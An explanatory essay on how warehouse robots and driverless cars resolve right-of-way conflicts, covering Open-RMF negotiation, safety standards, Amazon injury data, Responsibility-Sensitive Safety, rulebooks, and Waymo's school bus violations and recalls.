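Open-RMF is open-source software for sites that keep several fleet managers. *The State of Open RMF*, a talk at the robot developers' conference ROSCon, explains that central control is not always possible, because suppliers have their own management tools and different contractors may install and maintain them. Each fleet instead gets an adapter, a program that translates between its fleet manager and Open-RMF. The adapters send their robots' predicted positions and times to a shared schedule. According to a developer's answer in *Do all fleet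 adapters share the same graph?*, the fleets don't need the same map of routes, because the software compares the predicted paths directly.

The software gives each robot two circles. The smaller one approximates the robot's body, and the larger one is the area that other robots should stay out of. OSRF, the foundation behind the project, defines a conflict in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as one robot's body entering another's larger circle.

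Suppose the aisle is 20 meters long and both robots drive at 1 meter per second. The pallet robot plans to enter from the west end at 0 seconds, and the bin robot plans to enter from the east end at 5 seconds. At *t* seconds, with both in the aisle, the pallet robot would be *t* meters from the west end and the bin robot would be 25 − *t* meters from that end, so their centers would be 25 − 2*t* meters apart. If the circles have radii of 0.5 and 1 meter, the conflict begins when the centers are 1.5 meters apart, at 11.75 seconds. The schedule can detect the conflict as soon as both fleets have posted their plans, before either robot enters the aisle.

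The schedule then notifies both fleets, and they negotiate. Each proposes its preferred path and looks for paths that fit around the other's. In this invented case, they find three workable combinations.

| Combination | Pallet robot's delay | Bin robot's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet robot goes first, bin robot waits | 0 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Pallet robot goes first, bin robot uses the next aisle | 0 s | 18 s | 18 s |
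| Bin robot goes first, pallet robot waits | 25 s | 0 s | 25 s |

By default, Open-RMF treats all robots as equal and picks the plan with the lowest total delay, so the bin robot waits. If the bin robot's fleet manager uses VDA 5050, it sends the robot an order whose last released node is a waiting place beside the aisle's east end. The nodes in the aisle belong to the horizon, the part of the route that has not been released. The bin robot drives to the waiting place and stops. At 20 seconds the pallet robot leaves the aisle, and its adapter reports the new position. The bin robot's fleet manager then sends an update that releases the aisle nodes, and the robot drives through. If that update gets lost, the robot stays at the waiting place.

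*Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over* explains that when Open-RMF's shared schedule is down, robots can carry on with their tasks but don't know what the other fleets are doing. Robots also keep moving when a negotiation over conflicting plans fails. In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, a user, alex-roba, asked for a way to stop every robot involved. A developer replied that the team had deliberately decided, very early on, not to block robots in this situation. The choice is defensible if each robot can avoid collisions by itself, but it means nobody should count on Open-RMF to prevent them.

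Negotiating over paths also doesn't help much when two robots want the same place. In *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots* (2022), a developer says that the software isn't expected to handle several robots heading for one destination at the same time, because no set of paths can satisfy them all. In *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets*, Chakravarty describes an additional program for these cases that takes reservations for chargers, lifts and parking spots. Each robot gives the program a list of acceptable places. If one robot can use charger 1 or 2 and another can use only charger 2, it makes sense to send the first to charger 1.

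The lowest-total-delay rule is one of several norms that would work. A site's owner might prefer to let loaded robots go first, and can replace the rule because the code is open. The default could also reward a supplier whose software exaggerated its own delays. An owner who noticed could drop the supplier, a stronger sanction than competing fleets on a street can use on each other. Those fleets also have no common channel for negotiating. The listing for Open-RMF's traffic package, *rmf_traffic*, shows it was at version 3.5.0 in May 2025.

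MassRobotics, a robotics organization in Massachusetts, has a more modest standard. It says robots of different makes share information under the standard, including their location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks. In the aisle example, the bin robot's fleet manager could detect that the pallet robot was already inside and hold its own robot back. But if both robots entered at once, both fleet managers would have the robots' locations but no agreed way to decide which should reverse. Kap Choi of the company BlueBotics dates version 1.0 to May 2021 and notes that compliance is voluntary.

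### Keeping robots and workers apart

The simplest protection for workers is a fence. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) calls physical barriers the classical approach to safety around autonomous machines. Amazon fenced off its shelf-carrying robots, but someone still had to go in when a toy fell off a shelf or the robots jammed. Fortune (2019) described a worker who put on a light-up belt before entering the fenced area. The belt made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change course. She could hear robots she couldn't see, and found it "a little nerve-racking at first".

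A belt like this works only if the worker wears it, it transmits, and the robots respond. Lockout is stricter because it cuts the power and prevents anyone from restoring it while a person is inside. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot hazards in warehouse images, reproduces one warehouse's lockout rule for conveyors, which requires staff to stop the conveyor, switch it off, lock it and confirm that it isn't moving before anyone gets on it. Locking out a robot floor could stop hundreds of machines instead of one, so a company has a strong reason to prefer the belt for picking up a toy. Lockout is safer for repairs on a robot.

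Each robot that shares the floor with people needs its own way of detecting them. Typically, a laser scanner scans an area in front of the robot. The robot slows down if anything enters the outer part of that area and stops if anything enters the inner part. The inner part has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance, which is *vr* + *v*²/2*a* for speed *v*, reaction time *r* and braking rate *a*. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 meter per second squared, a robot needs 2.6 meters to stop from 2 meters per second and 0.8 meters from 1 meter per second.

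However, a scanner can't detect a worker behind a rack. If the worker steps out half a meter ahead of a robot moving at 1 meter per second, the robot will hit them even if the scanner works perfectly. Robots therefore need to slow down before blind corners, and a speed-limit zone is a convenient way to make them do so. But VDA 5050 sends zone messages over a wireless link without guaranteed delivery, and its specification states that it shouldn't be used as a safety standard, so the speed limit that protects people has to work even during a network failure.

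### What the safety standards require

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include most mobile warehouse robots. It requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop, and it sets reliability levels for the braking, speed-control and detection systems. The requirements vary with the surroundings. Where clearance is so tight that a truck could trap someone against a rack, the truck must go slowly and give a warning. The detection requirements are looser in enclosed areas that people can't enter while the trucks are running.

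ANSI/RIA R15.08 is the American standard for industrial mobile robots, including those that carry a robot arm. One part requires the manufacturer to design out hazards or guard against them. Another requires the integrator, the company that installs the robots, to assess the risks of each site, because a robot that is safe in a wide aisle may not be safe beside a loading dock.

Neither standard is a law, but companies must follow them when a contract or regulation requires it, and they influence how regulators judge an employer. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a general rule on machine safety and can cite an employer that has not assessed the risks of its robots, according to an article from the UNC School of Law. The article quotes the Robotics Industries Association, a trade group, as saying that OSHA will have no issue with an employer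 that meets the industry's consensus standards, specifically R15.06. That standard covers industrial robots that usually stay in one place. OSHA would probably treat R15.08, the counterpart for mobile robots, similarly, but the trade group's statement is not a promise from OSHA.

### The fire at Erith

Robots under one company's control can still collide. On 16 July 2021, three robots ran into each other at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. Robots at this type of site drive on top of a large grid and lift crates from the stacks below. About 800 staff left the building, and 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters came, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade had the fire under control more than 13 hours after receiving the call.

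Nobody was hurt in the incident at Ocado's Erith warehouse. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid and credited sprinklers and other measures, many of them added after a safety review in 2019. Ocado lost its whole Andover warehouse that year to a fire after an electrical fault, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. The Erith site handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and Ocado had to cancel thousands.

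Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided, so the fault could have been in the routing, a robot or something else. The fire is still a good reason not to rely on one layer of protection. Keeping workers off the grid protected them from the collision, but they still needed sprinklers and an evacuation plan.

### Do robots make warehouse work safer?

The debate about injuries is mostly about how robots that bring workers goods faster affect their backs and shoulders, with collisions a small part of it. Much of the evidence comes from Amazon, which has both robotic and conventional warehouses.

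In 2020 Reveal, an investigative news outlet, analyzed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic sites in 2019. OnLabor, a blog on labor issues, reports that this was over 54% more than at the non-robotic sites, which implies a rate of about 5.1 there. These are simple comparisons, and the two kinds of site may differ in other ways, such as order volume.

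Amazon objected to Reveal's use of the term "serious injury" and said the recovery time Amazon grants had inflated the figures. Data Amazon published for 2022 show the opposite result, with lower rates at robotic sites both for recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, and for injuries that cause at least a day of missed work.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), the most informative study, found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led only to lighter duties. An earlier version covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

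According to its repository entry, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* uses a "difference-in-differences-in-differences" design, which is stronger than a simple comparison. This design measures how the gap between two groups changes, and then whether that change is larger in some conditions than in others. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having older buildings, but not the effect of anything else that may have changed at robotic sites at the same time.

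The results make physical sense because robots take over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, which cause some of the worst injuries, and leave people standing at a station repeating a few movements. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) adds that the increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when orders peak.

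Together, the two changes can raise or lower the total, depending on the conventional site's mix of injuries. If a conventional site has 4 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages would give a robotic site 2.4 and 7.1, and the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. If the conventional site has 6 severe and 2 non-severe injuries, the total would fall from 8 to about 7.1. The total would stay the same if the conventional site had about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

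Different definitions of a serious injury probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The union coalition counts an injury as serious if it leads to either missed work or lighter duties. A strained shoulder that puts a worker on light duty is therefore serious in the coalition's figures but non-severe in the study by Burtch and colleagues, so both could be right about the same warehouse. A company that looked only at days missed would conclude that robots had made its sites safer and might overlook injuries that lead to lighter duties.

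### How fast people have to work

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the faster pace at robotic sites. Reveal had reported the same concern. Workers were expected to pick and scan about 100 items an hour at Amazon's traditional warehouses and as many as 400 at its robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020).

The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the committee's Democratic-led majority staff, describes two internal Amazon projects that studied worker injuries. One of them, Project Soteria, examined two temporary policies from the COVID-19 pandemic: more time off and a pause in discipline for workers who missed speed requirements. It found that both reduced the risk of injury and recommended keeping them. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations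 due to productivity concerns* recounts that company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity.

Project Elderwand estimated that a worker picking items could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a 10-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before the risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item takes one such movement, 400 items an hour would be about twice the limit. The comparison is rough because 400 was the top of the range and the two figures come from different years, but even a much lower rate would have exceeded the limit.

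Amazon rejects the committee's account, saying that its own economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that it never used the paper. A trial of enforced short breaks under Elderwand did not work. After six weeks of testimony, a Washington state judge ruled that regulators had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous, and the ruling was upheld on appeal. Amazon also says it bases its expectations on what the great majority of workers at a site already achieve. By its count, the rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023 and the rate of lost-time injuries by 75%, while deliveries became faster.

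The court ruling deserves weight because the judge heard experts from both sides. The argument about faster deliveries is weaker. Amazon attributes them to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting steps, not to people working harder, so the figures don't show what happens when people do work harder. The failed trial of short breaks doesn't show whether a cap on repetitions would work either. Lost-time injuries fell much more than recordable ones, which could mean that robots prevented the worst injuries but not the strains, or that Amazon put more injured workers on light duty instead of sending them home.

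Conveyors, like robots, can make warehouse work harder. For *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 of one American retailer's warehouses, which used robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Workers at the robotic sites had less control over their tasks and were less satisfied than those with carts, but their answers were much like those of workers with conveyors. Jobs were worse where robots brought shelves to a worker at a fixed station than where they traveled around the warehouse with the worker. The survey did not measure injuries, but workers at fixed stations are also the ones who repeat the same few movements all day.

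Employers have a good deal of choice over the pace of work. Cornell University's *Fast deliveries worsen conditions for e-commerce warehouse workers* (2026) describes surveys in which workers at Amazon's fulfillment centers reported more intense work and more problems with safety and injuries than workers in comparable jobs at Walmart. Better sensors won't change the pace, because the same robot can bring a worker 200 items an hour or 400. An employer that lowers the rate on its own may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, which is the usual argument for a limit that applies to every employer. Existing penalties are unlikely to have the same effect. According to the Senate report, OSHA's maximum fine in 2024 was just over $16,000 for each serious violation, and the agency proposed less than $300,000 in total fines for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years.

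## How does a driverless car settle right of way with human road users?

Pedestrians and human drivers don't reserve space as warehouse robots do, so a robotaxi has to rely on traffic law and on its software's predictions of what people will do. The law settles most encounters, because a red light or a stop sign gives one side priority and nearly everyone knows which, but it leaves the rest to judgment and custom.

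Some gaps in traffic law come from words such as "reasonable". Drivers owe other people reasonable care, and a court decides what that required only after a crash. Rules can also conflict. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, gives the example of a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The driver has to either cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, and drivers should do neither.

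Custom fills some of the gaps in traffic law and contradicts the law elsewhere. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive usually goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right has priority. If four arrive together, this rule leaves them in the same deadlock as Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots. Human drivers resolve it by waving or edging forward. In the "Massachusetts left", a driver turns left as soon as the light turns green, ahead of oncoming traffic that legally has priority, and local drivers half expect it. A car programmed with only the statutes would handle both situations badly.

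### A formula for reasonable care

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to define reasonable care precisely enough for a computer. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalizes five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
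- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

They wanted a model because test driving alone would take too long. Their target was one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. Showing that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the company would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

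The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum following distance, *d*:

*d* = max(0, *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + *at*²/2 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *at*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>))

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub>. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

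Suppose both cars are driving at 15 meters per second (34 mph), with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 meters per second squared. The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 meters and the front car covers about 14.06 meters. The rear car must therefore stay at least about 25.7 meters behind.

If the gap shrinks below *d*, the rear car has *t* seconds to respond and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that starts from a safe gap and always does this will not hit the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. This also holds in heavy traffic, because the software can calculate the required braking for each nearby car separately and apply the strictest requirement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step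 of a proof, to confirm the result for cars in a single lane.

Under RSS, a car with a green light has priority over cross traffic, but it must stop for another car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal, an approaching car may keep its speed on the assumption that they will stay on the sidewalk. If they step out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out too late for that, the car is not responsible under RSS for hitting them.

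Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car following the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) won't cause a crash. They accept that no car can rule out every crash, since a car boxed in on a highway can't prevent its neighbors from hitting it. RSS uses signs, signals and local law to determine who has priority on a given road, then calculates what each side must do.

### Who chooses the numbers?

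How well the formula works depends on the values put into it. The table changes one value at a time from the example above and also shows the resulting traffic flow, assuming that cars are 5 meters long and keep exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumption | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25.7 m | 1,760 |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 21.0 m | 2,080 |
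| Front car could stop instantly | 39.8 m | 1,210 |
| Rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 65.1 m | 770 |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 15.0 m | 2,700 |

Engineers can improve the values in the last two rows, because response time and braking are properties of the company's own car. The two rows about the front car depend on how hard a stranger might brake, which the company can't control and has to make an assumption about. If it assumes 6 m/s² and the stranger brakes at 8 m/s², its car could be 4.7 meters short of the room it needs. If it assumes the stranger could brake arbitrarily hard, its cars leave huge gaps and hold up traffic.

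A company that assumes gentle braking gets quicker trips and can shift some of the risk to other people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set reasonable values for braking. This is fairly clearly a problem that a better car can't solve alone.

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering society IEEE published in 2022, addresses part of the problem. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include in common situations, such as following another car or approaching a pedestrian. These include how hard the car in front may brake, how fast someone may be moving and how long they may take to respond. The standard does not set the values, so two companies can both comply while one assumes hard braking and the other assumes gentle braking. However, a regulator can now ask both for the same list of numbers.

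### Choosing which rule to break

RSS doesn't help much with the delivery truck, because every option there breaks a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) offer a method for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

In a rulebook, each rule gives a path a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. The rules are also ranked. If the ranking is complete, the software compares paths on the highest rule first, keeps those with the smallest violation, and uses the next rule only to break ties. The software rules out no path entirely, so the car always has a least bad option.

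One of their examples fits a double-parked truck well. The car has four possible paths.

| Path | Stuck behind the truck | Too close to the truck | Crosses the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | no | yes | no | short |
| Cross the line | no | no | yes | long |
| Cross the line and swing wide | no | no | yes | longest |

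Suppose getting stuck is the worst violation and taking a longer path is the least serious. The software then rejects stopping because every other option is better, and rejects swinging wide because there is a shorter way around. It can't choose between squeezing past and crossing the line until someone decides whether staying in the lane ranks above keeping clearance. If it does, the car squeezes past; otherwise, it crosses the line.

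Now suppose an oncoming car will pass in three seconds. The top-ranked rule, against collisions, stops the robotaxi from crossing immediately. A sensible driver would wait three seconds and then cross. A strict ranking could instead make the robotaxi squeeze past the truck, because being stuck for even three seconds counts as worse than any lack of clearance. Scoring can therefore matter as much as ranking, and the problem can be fixed by changing how the rule against being stuck measures a violation, for example by counting a car as stuck only after 20 seconds.

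Censi and colleagues also give a harder example, in which a car can't stop before it hits an obstacle and will hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerves. They put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that would be someone else's, so the car hits the obstacle. They say this captures the idea behind RSS. That seems right for the example, but a car following such a strict ranking would also avoid a scrape that was its own fault even if that meant a terrible crash that was someone else's. A company worried about lawsuits might like that order more than the public would. Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulation would settle such priorities after public debate and developers would fill in the details.

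### What if people know the car will stop?

Both methods either predict other people's behavior or assume limits on it. People can also change their behavior once they learn what a car will do.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball modeled a crosswalk as a game of chicken, like the two cars at the one-lane gap. Pedestrians usually hesitate to step in front of a human driver because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. A driverless car is sober, and its operator is very averse to hitting anyone. If pedestrians know that the car will always yield, their best response is to cross.

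As an illustration, suppose stepping out now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing 100 million seconds, or about three years. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in ten million. Few people would trust an unknown human driver that much, but they might trust a robotaxi, especially after watching it stop a hundred times.

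The car's delay depends heavily on how busy the street is. Suppose pedestrians reach a crossing at random, the car always yields, and it needs five clear seconds to get through. If one person arrives every five seconds on average, the car waits about 4 seconds. The wait rises to about 17 seconds with one person every two seconds, and to well over two minutes with one every second. Millard-Ball thought that always yielding could make neighborhoods much better places to walk, but that slow trips could put people off using driverless cars.

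Pedestrians can rely on a driverless car to yield only if it has room to stop. With the values in the RSS example, a car at 15 meters per second needs almost 40 meters to stop, so a pedestrian who steps out 20 meters ahead could be hit even if the car tries to yield. At 5 meters per second, the stopping distance is only about 7 meters. Pedestrians taking advantage of cautious cars should therefore be a problem mainly on slow, crowded streets and a minor one on fast roads. Habit and courtesy also restrain pedestrians, since plenty of people wait for a signal on an empty street and many would feel rude making a car full of passengers stop for them.

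Robots can also get stuck in a crowd when nobody is trying to exploit them. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Many planners predict each person's path separately and keep the robot out of everywhere that person might go. Suppose two people are standing 3 meters apart, and the radius of the area each might occupy grows by half a meter every second. The two areas meet after three seconds, so the planner finds no safe way between them and the robot stays put, although a human would walk through easily.

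Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate prediction alone won't keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. People get through crowds because each makes a little room for the others. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't make use of this, even if it predicts every path well. Their alternative predicted the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together, and in tests on recorded pedestrians it did about as well as the people or better. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also lets a car rely on others to adjust, for example by merging in front of a car that has room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter rule against ever making anyone else adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

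### Can a display replace a driver's wave?

A driverless car has no driver to wave a pedestrian across, so many designers have proposed putting lights or text on the outside. Experiments suggest that people need these signals less than one might expect.

For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a driver inside a car seat costume and sent the car out among real pedestrians. People noticed that nobody seemed to be driving, but most crossed without difficulty unless the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Clamann, Aubert and Cummings tested such displays and found that pedestrians relied mostly on older cues, such as how far away the vehicle was.

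Displays can also do harm. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah et al., 2022), 60 people used a simulator in which a light came on when a car was yielding. After many correct signals, the light came on but the car did not slow down, and 35% of the participants walked into the road. They were probably bolder because a simulator can't hurt them, but the result is still a good reason to treat early and obvious braking as the main signal. A display would be more useful if every company used the same one, because pedestrians can hardly learn a separate code for each fleet.

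In July 2023, activists in San Francisco began exploiting the caution of robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The group, Safe Street Rebel, objected to the city becoming a testing ground and targeted cars run by Waymo and its then competitor Cruise. The software kept a car stopped until someone removed the cone. A human driver would have got out and removed it. The protest showed how easily people could immobilize a robotaxi. It isn't evidence that ordinary pedestrians bully robotaxis, because the activists wanted attention rather than right of way. Better software might let a car drive to the curb with a cone on its hood, but preventing people from placing cones is a matter for law or persuasion.

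### Waymo's more assertive cars

By 2025 Waymo had concluded that its cars were too passive. Ludwick told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. The cars now go around a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double yellow line. One regular rider had avoided taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they handle the area as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better.

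Others noticed less welcome changes. A man using a crosswalk said a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign.

These maneuvers show different kinds of assertiveness. Crossing the line to get around a truck resolves a conflict between two rules, but the U-turn involved no such conflict, because the sign was clear and no other rule required the car to turn there. Waymo would not comment on particular incidents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, argues that the boundary between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.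 Someone at Waymo still has to choose where to set that boundary, and one software update then applies the choice to thousands of cars.

Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. This is important evidence about overall safety, but the figure includes the cars' earlier, more timid driving, so it can't show the effect of the change to more assertive driving. Comparing crashes, hard braking and near misses per mile before and after the relevant updates would be much more informative.

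Assertive driving only partly answers Millard-Ball's argument. A car that moves off promptly when it has priority gives people fewer chances to push in, and they may stop assuming that it will always wait. But it must still brake for anyone who steps out early enough for it to stop. People can learn this too, and faster than they could with human drivers, because the cars are easy to recognize and all run much the same software.

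### Why did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses?

Stopping for a school bus should be easier for a driverless car than negotiating right of way with other road users. When a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers generally must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). The agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

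The school district in Austin, Texas, released video from its bus cameras of 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August. The software had long included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

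In rulebook terms, the software had two sensible rules in the wrong order. It put moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. Waymo may not use rulebooks, but it describes the repair in similar terms, saying the new software no longer does this. The wrong order had done no known harm until an update to the prediction software exposed it, which suggests that companies need to retest old rules whenever they change their inputs.

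Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company decided on an urgent fix on 30 October. It had updated every affected car by 17 November, 56 days after the first case it knew of. The formal recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

### Did the fix hold?

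The violations continued after the recall, according to a spokesperson, and the Austin school district had counted 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. That count began three months before the August release, so the fault described in the recall was probably not the only cause.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi,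 Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

In this case the software stopped the car correctly, but a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The recall could not have fixed this, because it addressed cars that set off without relying on an agent's answer. The operator could give agents better views or better training. It could also program the car to stay put, whatever the agent says, while its own cameras still detect an extended stop arm. This might delay the car needlessly by a minute or so, but a wrong "No" from an agent puts children at risk. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

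Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports at least one more case in Austin, on 25 March. Then, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

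The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix does not by itself show that the fix failed. The fault was widespread on the road for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA has had much longer since then to find incidents. If there were 40 in the first two months and 60 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 20 to 6. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a secondary account of the filing, reports that NHTSA has kept the actual total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

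Austin's figures support a similar conclusion. The district recorded 19 violations in the roughly twelve weeks to mid-November and four more in the next ten weeks, which included some holidays. The numbers are small, but violations probably became less frequent. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If so, later work may have succeeded where the recall alone did not, though a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera films it. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, judged early on in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not completely fixed the problem, and the evidence since then supports him.

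The trouble extends beyond buses. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, in part because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Are human drivers any better?

Many human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin has recorded thousands of violations in a school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. On 12 January, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and that it wants them to do better than people around school buses too.

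The raw totals don't show whether Waymos or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped school bus. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the average Waymo may have done worse than the average human, even though humans committed thousands of violations and Waymos committed 23. A better comparison would be how often each group passes the stopped school buses it encounters. Waymo should be able to calculate its own rate from its cars' records, and bus cameras could provide the rate for human drivers.

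Human drivers and fleets also learn differently. Drivers tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket, a school police official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026), but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket gives one person a reason to change at once. With a fleet, engineers have to find the cause of the error, and until they do, every car running the faulty software can repeat it. Once they find it, they can correct all the cars within days, which ticketing could not do for human drivers.

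During that wait, the district asked Waymo to pause its service while children were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused. The company would have lost some rides at busy times, but a pause would have immediately prevented its cars from passing buses during those hours, whatever the cause, including the mistaken answer from Michigan. The case for a pause was strongest in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo knew that its cars were passing buses but had not finished fixing the problem.

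## What happens when driverless machines meet each other on the street?

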